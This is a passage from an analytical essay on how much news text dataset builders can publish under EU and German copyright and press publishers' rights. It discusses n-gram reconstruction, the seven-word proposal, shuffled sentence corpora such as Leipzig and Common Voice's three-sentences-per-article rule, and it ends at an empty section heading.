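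Technical work also gives some idea of how length affects recognisability. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) measures how much of a song or book appears in a large text collection, and it ignores matches shorter than five words because they often occur by coincidence. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) aims to stop people from finding the original of an anonymised document by searching for its wording. Its method marks sequences of up to eight words for rephrasing if they occur in too few documents.

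These methods fit Kamocki's view that three words are safer than seven. But they measure how easily someone can trace an extract, and a plain statement of fact can be easy to trace without being original.

### Rebuilding a sentence from short sequences

Kamocki's guidance concerns the length of each sequence, but a list of short sequences can still contain a complete sentence if they overlap. Suppose the local paper updates its ferry report, and the sentence now has 22 words:

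> The ferry that had outlived two owners and a fire limped out of harbour on Tuesday morning with only nine passengers aboard.

A program that extracts every 7-gram from a 22-word sentence starts at the first word and moves forward one word at a time. The last 7-gram starts at word 16, so there are 16 in total. For any length *n*, the number of sequences is 22 − *n* + 1.

| Words in each sequence | Number of sequences | Words shared with the next sequence |
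|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2 |
| 7 | 16 | 6 |
| 11 | 12 | 10 |

The first three 7-grams are:

- The ferry that had outlived two owners
- ferry that had outlived two owners and
- that had outlived two owners and a

A reader can rebuild the sentence even if the list is shuffled. Someone who starts with the first 7-gram can look for another that begins with its last six words, "ferry that had outlived two owners". That match adds the word "and". Repeating the step fourteen more times restores all 22 words. The builder has therefore published the whole sentence, even though each entry is limited to seven words.

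Someone can rebuild this sentence even from 3-grams if the builder lists them separately for each article. No word occurs twice in the sentence, so each two-word overlap leads to only one possible next entry. Combining the 3-grams from millions of articles makes rebuilding the sentence much harder. After "limped out of", the next entry could be "out of harbour", "out of work" or thousands of others. With 7-grams, combining the articles helps less, because few other reports will contain the same six words in a row.

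Removing sequences that occur only once would probably delete all sixteen 7-grams, while common 3-grams such as "on Tuesday morning" would remain. But if a hundred websites carried the same report, a filter based on a simple count would keep all sixteen.

Researchers have rebuilt real news articles in this way. *Free Access to World News* (2025) presents a method that uses GDELT Web News NGrams 3.0, a free dataset of overlapping fragments from online news. The dataset includes information about where each fragment appeared in its article, which helps the method order the fragments and join them into full text.

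The study presents this as a cheap way to create news collections while avoiding legal restrictions. That legal claim is doubtful in the EU, because in *Infopaq* the Court of Justice treated the possibility of reconstructing longer passages as a reason to find that a set of extracts contains protected text. A person who rebuilds an article also makes a new copy of it, and needs a legal basis for that copy even if every fragment was free to download.

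*Derived Text Formats*, guidance from the German research data consortium Text+, therefore makes publication depend on whether anyone can reconstruct the original. Dataset builders also have to check whether everything they release from the same texts, taken together, would make this possible. A combined list of 3-grams may be safe alone, but a second file giving each sequence's article and position could let users reconstruct the articles.

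## Germany's seven-word proposal and the press publishers' right

A newspaper may have a separate right over an extract that is not original enough for copyright. Germany created such a right for press publishers in 2013, and a dispute over how much text others could still use freely led to a proposed limit of seven words. Kamocki calls the same length a possible compromise for n-gram lists.

The German right lasted one year and covered the commercial display of press articles online. It applied only to search engines and services that prepare content in a similar way, such as news aggregators. Keese (2013), in *Stellungnahme für die Anhörung des Rechtsausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages*, called the bill a first step towards keeping journalism marketable online. He was an executive at the publisher Axel Springer and spoke for the newspaper and magazine associations.

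The statute exempted "single words" and "smallest text excerpts" (*kleinste Textausschnitte*). Parliament's legal affairs committee had added this wording so that search engines could describe a linked page briefly but usefully. The committee gave the three-word headline "Bayern schlägt Schalke" ("Bayern beats Schalke") as an example but set no maximum length.

### How the arbitration board reached seven words

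In 2014 a collecting society, which licenses rights for many publishers, published a tariff of up to 11% of a search engine's revenue. One operator disputed the tariff, and the case went to the arbitration board at the German Patent and Trade Mark Office. The board's decision, *Einigungsvorschlag* (Schiedsstelle beim Deutschen Patent- und Markenamt, 2015), is a proposed settlement, not a court judgment.

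The collecting society said that an ordinary search result showed 20 to 30 words of a press article, including the headline. It wanted to exempt only headlines of up to six words. It argued that Parliament had created the right to make search engines pay, so their typical snippets could not be free. It also pointed out that courts had given full copyright protection to sentences of four, nine, twelve and fourteen words. It reasoned that the new right could not be harder to obtain than copyright, so the free length had to be well below those figures.

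The search engine asked for a safe harbour of 350 characters and a case-by-case test of whether anything longer was useful. It said its snippets were just long enough for people to judge whether a page was relevant, and did not replace a visit. It argued that a cap set too low would harm everyone, and that setting one properly required an empirical study.

The board rejected both positions. The statute referred to text excerpts in general, so the board saw no basis for a rule about headlines, which might not contain the user's search term. Allowing 350 characters would have left the law with nothing to regulate in search results.

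The board still thought it had to name a number, because a search engine answers queries automatically and its operator cannot program it to apply an undefined limit. It treated "single words" and "smallest text excerpts" as two examples of one exception. It then proposed seven words, relying on rulings about the word *einzelne* ("single" or "individual") in other provisions of the copyright statute, such as those on copies for private use and the reprinting of individual articles. The number is therefore based more on how German courts read "single" than on any finding about how much of an article seven words reveal.

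A user's search terms did not count towards the seven-word limit, so a search for "ferry harbour" could return nine words. If an extract went over the limit, the whole extract was chargeable, including its first seven words.

The board also let a search engine show several excerpts from the same publication, provided each stayed within the limit. This makes its rule a poor guide for datasets, because it would allow every overlapping 7-gram from the ferry sentence, and a reader could rebuild the sentence from those. The board thought hardly anyone would piece an article together from repeated searches when they could open the page. That is plausible for newspaper readers, but less so for people who want news text in bulk.

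The publishers lost the case on other grounds. The tariff was based on the search engine's whole German revenue, and the collecting society had not shown that this revenue came from press excerpts. The operator reported that showing some publishers' content only as links for two weeks had not affected its revenue. The board noted a considerable effect on those publishers' traffic. It described its solution as a compromise, admitted it still had doubts and urged the parties to settle. Kamocki reported in 2021 that the seven-word recommendation no longer appeared on the patent office's website, although the office does publish the decision with the parties' names removed.

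### Three words, eight words and no number

In September 2019 the CJEU held that German courts could not apply the 2013 law, because Germany had not notified the European Commission of the draft. The search engine had raised the same objection before the arbitration board. By the time of the ruling, the EU had adopted its own press publishers' right, in Article 15 of Directive 2019/790, and Germany had to write a new statute.

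The justice ministry's draft of January 2020 listed examples of what would normally be free, without setting a word limit. These were the headline, a preview image of up to 128 by 128 pixels, and up to three seconds of sound or video. In its *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2020), the internet industry association eco welcomed the exemption for headlines, partly because an article's web address often contains its headline. But it argued that a link is useful only with some text or a picture, and asked for the exemption to cover the title plus 5 to 10% of the article.

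Three associations of press publishers opposed the exemption for headlines and wanted a limit of three consecutive words, according to Kamocki's *When Size Matters. Legal Perspective(s) on N-grams*. Kamocki notes that headlines can be longer than seven words, so the draft could have freed more text than the board's seven-word limit. He also infers that publishers who would let news aggregators show three words should let linguists use at least that many.

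Kamocki's inference is reasonable as a prediction of whom publishers are likely to sue, but weaker as a legal argument, because the associations were lobbying about aggregators and did not give researchers a licence. He adds that three German words can convey a lot because German builds long compound nouns, and that English or French publishers might accept slightly longer extracts.

On 1 April 2020, the ministry briefly posted a new draft that defined a short extract as no more than eight words. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Schnellschuss* (2020), a commentary from an alliance of authors' and performers' organisations, reports that the ministry had not agreed the text with the other departments involved.

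The government's bill of February 2021 contained neither a word limit nor the list of examples. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2021), a civil liberties organisation, warned parliament that this would cause years of litigation, and asked mainly for a clear exemption for headlines. Parliament left the definition out of the final law too. For a different purpose, the bill did set a threshold of 160 characters, down from 1,000 in an earlier draft, below which upload platforms could presume that a user's text was lawful. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte criticised this threshold.

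The ferry sentence has twenty words and 111 characters, including spaces. The proposals would have treated it as follows:

| Proposal | What would be free | The ferry sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting society, 2015 | Headlines of up to six words | Not free |
| Search engine, 2015 | 350 characters | Free |
| Arbitration board, 2015 | Seven words, plus the search terms | Not free, unless the search terms supply thirteen of its words |
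| Ministry draft, January 2020 | Headlines, as one example | Unclear, because it is not a headline |
| Publishers' associations, 2020 | Three words | Not free |
| eco, 2020 | Headline plus 5–10% of the article | Free if the article has at least 200 words (at 10%) or 400 (at 5%) |
| Ministry draft, April 2020 | Eight words | Not free |
| Final law, 2021 | "Very short extracts" | Undecided |

A dataset builder therefore cannot cite German law for a seven-word limit. The board was interpreting a phrase that is no longer in force, from a law that German courts could not apply. It also stressed that "smallest" is narrower than "very small", which suggests that the present wording, "very short", might allow more than seven words. But under the directive's recitals, the exclusion should be interpreted in a way that keeps the publishers' right effective.

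Publishers and search engines have made deals even though the law sets no word limit. In 2023 Google agreed to pay Corint Media, which represents publishers, €3.2 million a year while the patent office considered their dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Google Agrees to Pay German Publishers Annually for News Content* (2023). Google also licenses what it calls "Extended News Previews" under the new German right. Kamocki thought a 2021 agreement between Google and French publishers probably defined how long an extract could be used freely, but the parties had not published its terms when he wrote.

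### What Article 15 covers

Article 15 gives publishers established in the EU, including news agencies, exclusive rights over the online use of their press publications by information society service providers (broadly, businesses that offer services over the internet). A press publication is a collection of mainly journalistic texts, such as a newspaper, magazine or news site that appears regularly under one title. Academic journals do not qualify. The Irish paper that reported on the ferry would have the right, but a paper in Virginia would not.

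The EU right is broader than the German right of 2013. It covers copying press publications as well as making them available to the public, and it is not limited to search engines and similar services. It lasts two years from the start of the year after publication. Because its purpose is to protect investment, on the usual reading it can cover a sentence too unoriginal for copyright.

Four kinds of use remain free:

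- private or non-commercial use by individual users
- hyperlinks
- individual words and very short extracts
- the facts that an article reports

Publishers also cannot use the right to block the use of texts whose copyright has expired, such as a poem from 1850 reprinted in a newspaper. The ordinary copyright exceptions, including quotation, also apply to the press publishers' right. A linguist who may quote the ferry sentence under copyright law therefore does not need separate permission under Article 15.

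A "very short extract" is free only under Article 15, so the builder still has to check whether copyright protects it.

### Whether the extract replaces the article

Some EU countries repeat the directive's wording. Like Germany's current law, the Austrian provision, available on JUSLINE, excludes single words and "very short extracts" without defining them.

Article 43-bis of Italy's copyright law defines very short extracts without a word limit. An extract qualifies if it does not remove the need to read the whole article. Similarly, under French law, very short extracts lose their exemption if they replace the publication or save the reader from consulting it.

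This test can give a different result from a word count. "Ferry sinks, nine passengers rescued" has only five words but may tell many readers all they wanted to know, while a forty-word sentence about the ship's previous owners from the end of the article would do that for almost nobody. Journalists usually put the main news first, so a dataset of opening sentences would be at more legal risk in Italy than one of randomly chosen sentences.

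A dataset builder has a good argument under the Italian test, because nobody reads a file of a million unconnected sentences to follow the news. Publishers could answer that such a file replaces the archive they would like to license to AI developers. But the Italian definition concerns the need to read the article, not lost licensing income, so the builder's argument fits its wording better.

The test is hard to automate because a program can cut every extract to seven words but cannot easily detect whether those words reveal the story's main point. The arbitration board insisted on a number for this reason. A dataset builder with millions of articles has the same problem, and could reasonably combine a low word limit with a rule against taking headlines and opening sentences.

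The exclusion may also matter for chatbot-written text. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that Article 15 does not cover chatbot summaries that paraphrase content within very short extracts.

### Meta v AGCOM and the Streamz opinion

Italian law requires online services to negotiate payment with publishers and to hand over the data needed to calculate it. During the talks, a service may not make the publisher's content less visible in search results. If the two sides fail to agree, the communications regulator AGCOM sets the amount. Meta challenged AGCOM's 2023 payment criteria before a court in Rome, which referred the case to the CJEU.

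The CJEU ruled on 12 May 2026 that EU law permits such a system under certain conditions, which are listed in its press release, *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications* (2026). The payment must be in return for permission to use the publications, and publishers must remain able to refuse permission or grant it for free. Member States cannot make a service pay if it does not use press publications. Advocate General Szpunar had given similar advice, according to SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation* (2025).

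The ruling did not settle how long a free extract can be. The Italian court's questions, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C‑797/23 / Judgment* (2026), were about payment, negotiation and the regulator's powers. The European Publishers Council, a lobby group, announced in *EPC Welcomes Landmark CJEU Ruling Protecting Publishers' Rights Against Tech Giants* (2026) that the CJEU had agreed Meta should compensate publishers for using snippets. This overstates the result, because the CJEU left the Italian court to check whether the national law meets the conditions, and did not decide whether any particular snippet was long enough to need permission.

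The judgment has two indirect consequences for extract length. An extract short enough to fall outside Article 15 presumably requires no payment, since the publisher has no right over it to license. The CJEU also described Article 15(1) as full harmonisation, according to *Italian transposition of press publishers’ right may be compatible with EU law* (Rosati, 2026). Countries may add detailed rules for applying the publishers' rights but cannot redefine them.

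The CJEU could easily go on to give "very short extract" a single EU meaning, as *Infopaq* did for reproduction "in part". A country's seven-word limit, or Italy's test, would then be valid only if it matched the CJEU's reading. Until the CJEU rules, a dataset builder cannot assume that one country's definition will apply in another.

On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar gave his opinion in *Streamz*, a challenge to a Belgian law by companies including subsidiaries of Google and Meta. He advised that Article 15 does not apply when publishers themselves put their publications on an online service, but that a provider's reuse of a publication already available online is a separate act that needs the publisher's permission. This account relies on a summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian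 legislation* (2026), which reports no view on extract length. The opinion does not bind the CJEU, which will rule later.

If the CJEU follows him, a dataset host covered by Article 15 could not argue in its defence that the newspaper had already published the ferry report for free. It would have to rely on the length of the extract, an exception or a licence.

### Universities and platforms that host datasets

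An excerpt's length matters under Article 15 only if the dataset's host is an information society service provider that uses the publication online. EU law defines an information society service as one normally provided for remuneration, at a distance, by electronic means and at the recipient's request.

A university that posts a sentence dataset for free download can argue that its service falls outside the definition because nobody pays for it. The purpose of Article 15 supports this. Kamocki describes the right as protection against commercial news aggregators and "not directly relevant for language research". In *Meta v AGCOM* the CJEU was concerned with services that earn money from news and know far more than publishers about how much they earn, which is very different from a linguistics department giving away its corpus.

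Publishers can argue that Article 15 is not limited to aggregators. Advertising, rather than users, can also fund an information society service. A university that sells commercial licences for its corpus, or runs the download site with a technology company's money, looks more like a service provider. It may not be able to rely on the exclusion for non-commercial use either, because that exclusion covers "individual users". eco complained in 2020 that it was unclear whether carrying advertisements or posting on a commercial social network made a use commercial.

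The university has the better argument if its download is free and publicly funded, although the CJEU has not decided the point. Companies that download the file cannot rely on the university's position. A business that displays the sentences in an online product has to assess its own use under Article 15.

A company that hosts other people's datasets and charges for subscriptions or computing power is much more likely to be a service provider. It is unclear, though, whether the company uses the newspaper's text when a researcher uploaded the file. Rosati expects litigation in several countries over whether services use the press publications that their users post. She compares the question with earlier cases about video platforms such as YouTube, where the CJEU considered whether the platform did more than provide the means to share files. On that approach, a host that only stores the file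 has a good defence, but the defence is weaker if the host selects news datasets, displays sentences from them on its own pages and promotes them.

The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, treats "online use" as the term that defines the scope of Article 15. Posting a dataset for download fits that term more easily than training a model on the dataset does, and some lawyers argue that training is not covered.

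A builder who does not need recent news can avoid these questions by waiting. If the ferry report appeared in March 2026, the press publishers' right in it expires at the end of 2028, although any copyright continues for decades. To do this, the builder has to record each article's publication date. Revised articles are riskier, because neither the directive nor the 2020 draft made clear whether revising or republishing an article starts a new term. eco asked German legislators to clarify this.

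## The Leipzig Corpora Collection and shuffled sentences

A builder who needs recent news cannot wait for the press publishers' right to expire, but can lower the legal risk by publishing sentences in random order, so that nobody can read the articles they came from. The Leipzig Corpora Collection (Wortschatz Leipzig in German), which Leipzig University runs with two partner institutions, has done this for about twenty years. It offers more than 900 corpora (text collections) in more than 250 languages. For some languages it holds several hundred million sentences, according to Wortschatz Leipzig's *About the Project*.

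### From the news site to a list of sentences

Biemann, Heyer and colleagues, in *The Leipzig Corpora Collection*, described the method in 2007, and the Leipzig Corpora Collection's *FAQ* outlines the current version. The main steps are:

1. A crawler downloads articles from news sites, often by following RSS feeds, which list a site's new items.
2. Software strips out the HTML code and identifies the language of each article.
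3. The software splits the text into sentences. It uses punctuation, the HTML tags that mark the ends of headlines and paragraphs, and a list of abbreviations, so that it does not stop at "Dr."
4. It removes duplicates, sentences in other languages, and fragments such as menus.
5. It gives each remaining sentence a random number and sorts the sentences by that number.
6. The project deletes the original articles.
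7. The project publishes the sentences. For standard downloads it takes the first 10,000, 30,000, 100,000, 300,000 or 1 million from the shuffled list.

The cleaning removes many sentences. In an Icelandic web corpus of 19 million, just one rule, against too many full stops, removed 1.3 million. The ferry sentence would pass the cleaning because it is a complete English sentence with one full stop.

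Biemann and colleagues preferred crawling to asking publishers for their text or using newspaper collections on CD, because crawling yields a lot of text with few resources. Biemann, Bildhauer and others report in an article in *Webkorpora in Computerlinguistik und Sprachforschung*, edited by Schneider, Storrer and Mehler (2013), that the project crawled news sites exhaustively. On other websites it took only five to twenty pages per domain in each round. It therefore copied far more from newspapers than from most websites, even though each download contains only a sample.

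### Putting an article back together

Shuffling sentences hides which ones came from the same article only if the corpus builder also withholds their sources. The Leipzig Corpora Collection's *Format download file* lists a file of sources with dates and another file that matches each sentence to its source. Wortschatz Leipzig confirms that users can trace a sentence to its original article with this metadata. Anyone can therefore regroup the sentences by article, although the files do not give their original order.

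Suppose someone does this for the ferry report and finds three sentences:

- She blamed a blocked fuel line.
- The ferry that had outlived two owners and a fire limped out of harbour on Tuesday with nine passengers aboard.
- Captain Nora Keane brought it back on one engine.

Most readers could restore the order in a few seconds. "It" refers to the ferry and "she" to the captain, so the ferry sentence comes first and the fuel line last. Longer articles are harder to reorder, but pronouns, dates and names give similar clues.

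Sampling usually prevents this. Suppose the project draws 1 million sentences at random from a pool of 30 million, roughly the number of German newspaper sentences searchable on its website. Each sentence then has a one in thirty chance of being selected. About half of all twenty-sentence articles would have no sentences in the download, 35% would have one, and 14% would have two or more. Almost none would appear in full.

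The protection is weaker for a language with little online news, where a download might include most of what the crawler found. Dataset builders who copy the Leipzig method should therefore check how much of each article ends up in the published file. If it is a large share, omitting the file that links sentences to sources would help, but users could then no longer credit the newspaper or remove its sentences on request.

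### The limit of about 250 characters

The Leipzig project also sets a maximum sentence length. *Vergleichbarkeit von sprachstatistischen Messungen* (Quasthoff and Eckart, 2011) explains that the share of junk among longer automatically extracted sentences rises steadily with length, often because the software has joined a headline to the first sentence or missed a full stop. Nobody can check hundreds of millions of sentences by hand, so for many European languages the project found it sensible to ignore anything longer than about 250 characters.

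Their chart of a typical corpus ends at 255 characters. This more exact figure may come from MySQL, the database software the project used. Early versions of MySQL limited an ordinary variable-length text column to 255 characters, the largest number that fits in one byte.

The limit on sentence length is therefore technical. Quasthoff and Eckart discuss it only as a matter of data quality and test how it affects measurements. In a Spanish newspaper corpus, sentences averaged 134 characters without a limit and 122 with a limit of 250. A limit of 150 would have cut the average to 84.

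A 255-character limit would do little to prevent copyright infringement, since a builder could publish the ferry sentence twice and stay within it. The 256-character cap in the *Meltwater* licence was only a contract term, so it doesn't support the Leipzig number.

### The claim that single sentences are free

According to the Leipzig Corpora Collection's *Announcement* (2006), the project's design helped with copyright because users could not reconstruct the documents and because "single sentences are not protected by copyright".

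The second reason was too broad even in 2006. A German court had protected the canopy bed slogan long before then, and the *Infopaq* ruling directly contradicted the claim in 2009.

Biemann and colleagues were more careful in 2007. They wrote that storing whole texts and letting people retrieve them would be an unacceptable violation of copyright, and that shuffling "has been considered safe" under German law, but they named no ruling or expert to support this. They also pointed out that search engines crawl the web, store what they find and show snippets. That comparison is weaker now, because German publishers obtained a right against such snippets in 2013.

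The project no longer makes the 2006 claim in its main explanations. The Leipzig Corpora Collection now tells users that its source material is subject to copyright, and that it therefore splits and shuffles the texts "to destroy the original document structure". Wortschatz Leipzig similarly argues that nobody can reconstruct the full texts, and adds data protection as a second purpose. This reasoning fits *Infopaq* better than the 2006 claim, because it does not depend on every sentence being unoriginal. But the project does not explain what permits it to publish the sentences that are original.

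The licence does not fill that gap. Wortschatz Leipzig's *Terms of Usage* place the downloadable corpora under the Creative Commons licence CC BY, which allows any use, including commercial use, if the user credits the source. Other data on the site carry a stricter licence that excludes commercial use. Like any open licence on a finished dataset, CC BY covers only the project's own contribution, so a company that trains a model on the download cannot rely on the licence if a newspaper complains about the ferry sentence.

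### What shuffling changes in law

Reporters choose what to tell first in an article, what to hold back and how to move from one point to the next, and those choices can be original even where the individual sentences are plain. Shuffling the sentences removes this part of the reporter's work from the published file.

Shuffling also makes the file a poor substitute for the newspaper, which helps under the Italian and French tests for very short extracts. If the sample is sparse enough, shuffling reduces the risk of reconstruction that counted against the clipping service in *Infopaq*.

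Shuffling does not change the sentences themselves. The ferry sentence appears word for word in the Leipzig format, including "outlived" and "limped". If its combination of words is original, publishing it copies protected text, regardless of which article the next line comes from. A newspaper that sued over this sentence would not have to prove that anyone could rebuild the article.

Shuffling also does not provide a legal basis for copying the whole article beforehand. The exception for research mining, which a later section covers, is more likely to provide one.

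For older corpora, the press publishers' right has already expired, so users now have to consider only copyright. The project puts the year in the name of each corpus, so *deu_news_2023* contains German news from 2023. The press publishers' right in articles published that year expired at the end of 2025.

### The Mannheim corpus that must be deleted

The Leibniz Institute for the German Language (IDS) in Mannheim also has a shuffled newspaper corpus, but treats it very differently. The file, 20cbt, contains all the sentence-like segments from a selection of German texts, including the weekly *Die Zeit*, the magazine *Der Spiegel* and the daily *taz*. Each line gives a text identifier, a date and one sentence, and the lines are in random order.

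IDS states that the corpus contains "copyrighted and licensed material". For that reason, only members of one research project may share it, "although the sentences are shuffled", and they must delete it when the project ends. The project, funded from 2022 to 2024, studied the basic concepts of the twentieth century. IDS bases the sharing on section 60d of the German copyright statute, the exception for text and data mining in research.

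Leipzig and Mannheim are subject to the same statute, but Leipzig lets anyone download its sentences for any purpose, while Mannheim does not consider shuffling enough to share the file outside the project. No court appears to have decided whether a shuffled corpus of this kind infringes copyright.

Differences between the two collections explain part of the contrast. 20cbt includes every sentence from its sources, while a standard Leipzig download contains a sample. With the identifier and date, users could group the sentences from a text and perhaps reconstruct much of it. IDS also explains how to look up a sentence from the file in its search system.

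Contracts probably matter as well. The file comes from the institute's German Reference Corpus. According to IDS's *Corpora of Written Language*, written agreements with copyright holders permit in-house, non-commercial scientific use of the corpus. If the institute released the sentences to everyone, it could breach those agreements even if copyright law allowed the release, and it could lose the trust of publishers whose texts it still wants. Leipzig crawls public websites and does not depend on publishers in the same way.

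Mannheim's caution is therefore weak evidence that shuffling fails in law, and stronger evidence that a research institute with a long record of licensing text did not want to rely on shuffling alone. A builder who holds text under a licence should follow Mannheim's example, because a promise not to share the sentences still applies after they are shuffled.

### Other shuffled collections

WMT, an annual machine translation competition, distributes News Crawl, a large collection of news gathered since 2007. According to WMT's *translation task* (2022), the organisers let anyone use the competition's data for research but tell users to consult the original owners about other uses. These terms are more cautious than Leipzig's CC BY licence, even though WMT also offers the Leipzig corpora to competitors as training data.

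For German, Czech and English, WMT also offers versions of News Crawl that keep document boundaries and leave the text unsplit. Shuffling therefore gives publishers little protection in these languages, because researchers can get the same articles in readable form from the same organisers. WMT's main safeguard for these languages must be its research condition.

The One Billion Word Benchmark, a dataset for comparing how well language models predict text, took its sentences from WMT. Its build instructions, *README.corpus generation checkpoints*, list downloaded files with names such as "news.2007.en.shuffled". The sentences were already shuffled before the benchmark's builders processed them, so the benchmark is not evidence that a second team independently judged shuffling to be legally safe.

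The Czech National Corpus shuffles larger pieces of text. It divides the downloadable versions of its SYN corpora into blocks of up to 100 words, breaking only between sentences, and randomises the order of the blocks within each document. Linguists can usually still see what "it" or "she" refers to. But a 100-word block has room for five sentences like the one about the ferry, so it is more likely to contain something original. The original order is also easier to recover, because a 300-word article makes about four blocks, which have only 24 possible orders.

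| Collection | Longest continuous passage | Link to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | One sentence, usually up to about 250 characters | Source and date |
| 20cbt | One sentence | Text identifier and date |
| News Crawl, shuffled files | One sentence | None |
| News Crawl, document versions | Whole article | Document boundaries |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | One sentence | None |
| Czech SYN downloads | Up to 100 words | Blocks grouped by document |

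### Formats that nobody can read

Some builders go further and publish derived text formats instead of sentences. These formats keep information about a text but remove so much of the word order, or so many of the words, that people can no longer read it. A builder might publish how often each word occurs in an article, replace most words with labels such as "noun" and "verb", or release a combined list of short n-grams.

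The Leipzig Corpora Collection publishes word statistics alongside its sentences. For each word, it lists the words that appear unusually often directly to its left, directly to its right, or anywhere in the same sentence. The entry for "ferry" might include "passengers" and "harbour". These lists are useful to dictionary editors but don't show how a particular reporter described a particular ship.

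Google took a similar approach with a web corpus of about a trillion English words. It released only counts of sequences of up to five words, and dropped every sequence that occurred fewer than forty times. This filter might keep "limped out of" but would almost certainly remove "outlived two owners and a". In the volume edited by Schneider and colleagues, Biemann, Bildhauer and their co-authors consider the data "of limited use for linguistic purposes", though researchers have used it to find words that often occur together. The high cut-off reduces the copyright risk but also removes the rare expressions that interest many linguists.

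The Leipzig downloads include an index that gives each word's sentence number and, in some cases, its position in the sentence. If the index records that a sentence has "The" in position 1, "ferry" in position 2 and so on, a short program can restore the whole sentence. This does no extra harm in Leipzig's case, since the project publishes the sentences anyway. But a dataset builder who withheld the sentences and released such an index would still be publishing their full text. The reconstruction test that Text+ recommends should therefore cover index files too.

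Document structure can also be recovered. ParaCrawl is a collection of web sentences paired with their translations. *Recovering document annotations for sentence-level bitext* (2024) reports that ParaCrawl's processing destroyed the order of the documents. The paper restores document information for ParaCrawl and two other collections, and the result was released as *ParaDocs*. ParaCrawl also distributes metadata about its sentences, so this does not prove that documents can be rebuilt from shuffled text alone. It does suggest that builders should treat every file they have released about a corpus, including old versions, as something that could help reconstruct its original order.

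### What models lose without context

The Leipzig project warned from the start, in its 2006 announcement, that shuffled data are no help with tasks "that go beyond sentence boundaries". This limitation hardly matters for dictionaries, spelling checkers and word statistics.

Sentence order does matter for translation. Translating "It had nine passengers aboard" into German depends on what "it" refers to. The pronoun is *sie* for a ferry (*die Fähre*), *es* for a boat (*das Boot*), and *er* for a steamer (*der Dampfer*). The previous sentence usually identifies the vessel, but shuffling separates the two sentences. A model trained only on single sentences can't learn to use that context, and will tend to produce whichever pronoun is most common.

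Older translation systems could not use long passages anyway, so few people noticed the missing context. The developers of ParaDocs argue that models can now handle long texts but lack suitable training data, because most large collections have discarded information about documents. When they trained translation models on the restored passages, the models translated documents better and became no worse at single sentences.

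The One Billion Word Benchmark gives weaker evidence about language models in general. In 2019 OpenAI tested GPT-2 on eight collections of text without training it on them specifically, and it beat the best earlier results on all except the One Billion Word Benchmark. OpenAI's researchers suggested that this was due to the benchmark's size and to the shuffling, which left GPT-2 no earlier sentences to draw on. The test cannot separate these causes, and the earlier models had the advantage of having been trained on the benchmark itself.

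A shuffled corpus, however large, is therefore of little use to a developer who wants to train a model to follow an argument or summarise a report. The developer needs whole articles, or at least long passages, and a licence or copyright exception that covers copying text of that length.

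## Common Voice and the limit of three sentences per article

A speech recogniser can learn from single sentences read aloud, so removing the surrounding text harms it much less than it harms a translation model. The Mozilla Foundation's Common Voice project collects such recordings. Volunteers record themselves reading sentences shown on its website, and other volunteers check the recordings against the text. The project began with English in July 2017 and opened to other languages in June 2018, according to *Common Voice* (2019). By December 2025 it had 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages, according to Mozilla's *Release live* (2025).

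Developers need both the recording and the sentence, because the model learns to produce the sentence from the recording. Any restriction on the text would therefore also restrict people who use the speech. Mozilla decided to accept only CC0 text, whose owner has given up all rights, so that universities, startups and hobbyists could use the recordings without asking permission. That ruled out most recent writing, including nearly all news.

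### Why Mozilla needed 600,000 articles

By 2019, volunteers had submitted 424,000 sentences in 45 languages, but only 79,000 had passed review and reached the main site. Mozilla wanted 2,000 hours of checked speech per language, which it considered the minimum for training its own speech recogniser. It also wanted no more than one recording of each sentence. It assumed that a sentence takes four seconds to read, so each language needed 1.8 million sentences.

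In 2019, Mozilla announced that, on legal advice, it could use up to three random sentences from each Wikipedia article under fair use, a four-factor defence in American copyright law. At that rate, 1.8 million sentences require 600,000 articles. Mozilla estimated that a commercial-quality system might need up to 10,000 hours of speech, which would take 3 million articles. It acknowledged that Wikipedia was too small for this in some languages.

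English has come close to the original target. The datasheet for version 25.0 of the English dataset lists 1,537,302 sentences from Wikipedia, 93% of the total (Common Voice, 2026). With at most three per article, they must come from at least 512,434 articles. The average English recording lasts 5.3 seconds instead of four, so 2,000 hours would take about 456,000 articles.

According to the Turkish datasheet from Common Voice (2025), the project extracted 348,500 sentences from the smaller Turkish Wikipedia in November 2023. That is about a fifth of the target, but volunteers had recorded and approved only about 63,000 different Turkish sentences from all sources, so a shortage of text was no longer the main obstacle.

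### How the extraction tool enforces the limit

Mozilla does not trust contributors to count sentences themselves. They write the extraction rules for their language, and Mozilla runs the extraction. *What is the Sentence Extractor* and the tool's instructions from Common Voice describe the process:

1. A program turns a downloadable copy of Wikipedia into plain text.
2. A contributor writes rules for the language, such as which symbols to allow, and usually a list of rare words to exclude.
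3. At least three native speakers check a sample of 100 to 500 sentences and estimate the error rate.
4. Once Mozilla accepts the rules, an automatic process extracts up to three suitable sentences from each article.

Contributors can run the tool on their own computers to test their rules, but Mozilla does not accept files they export themselves. It also does not repeat the extraction for a finished language, even if the rules have since improved. For French, *Question about CV Sentence Extractor quality and your experience* offers only a new extraction from articles written after the first extraction in 2019. A second random draw from the same article would probably pick different sentences, so the article could contribute six in total.

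Some contributors instead pasted Wikipedia sentences into the project's submission form. The form's maintainer removed those sentences, explaining in *Sentence Approval Upvotes* that the form could not guarantee the limit of three per article.

Mozilla's tool has to process all of Wikipedia to extract a few sentences from each article. This step is easy to justify because Wikipedia's licence, CC BY-SA, allows anyone to copy full articles on certain conditions. A dataset builder who scrapes a newspaper has no such licence to copy its articles.

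Mozilla later extended the rule to Wikisource, an online library of documents and books, after a contributor asked about its Bengali collection. The legal team agreed on the same terms, according to *Can I use Wikisource(CC0) for sentence collection*. The project applied the limit even to public domain pages, where it has no legal purpose, because a software error in reading the copyright tags could otherwise let in the full text of a protected work.

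A contributor also asked whether the limit applied to a whole book or to each chapter, but the discussion did not settle the question. One of the project's developers pointed out that Wikisource gives each chapter of *Adventures in Contentment* its own page, which the tool might treat as a separate article. A book with twenty chapters could then contribute sixty sentences.

### The separate limit on sentence length

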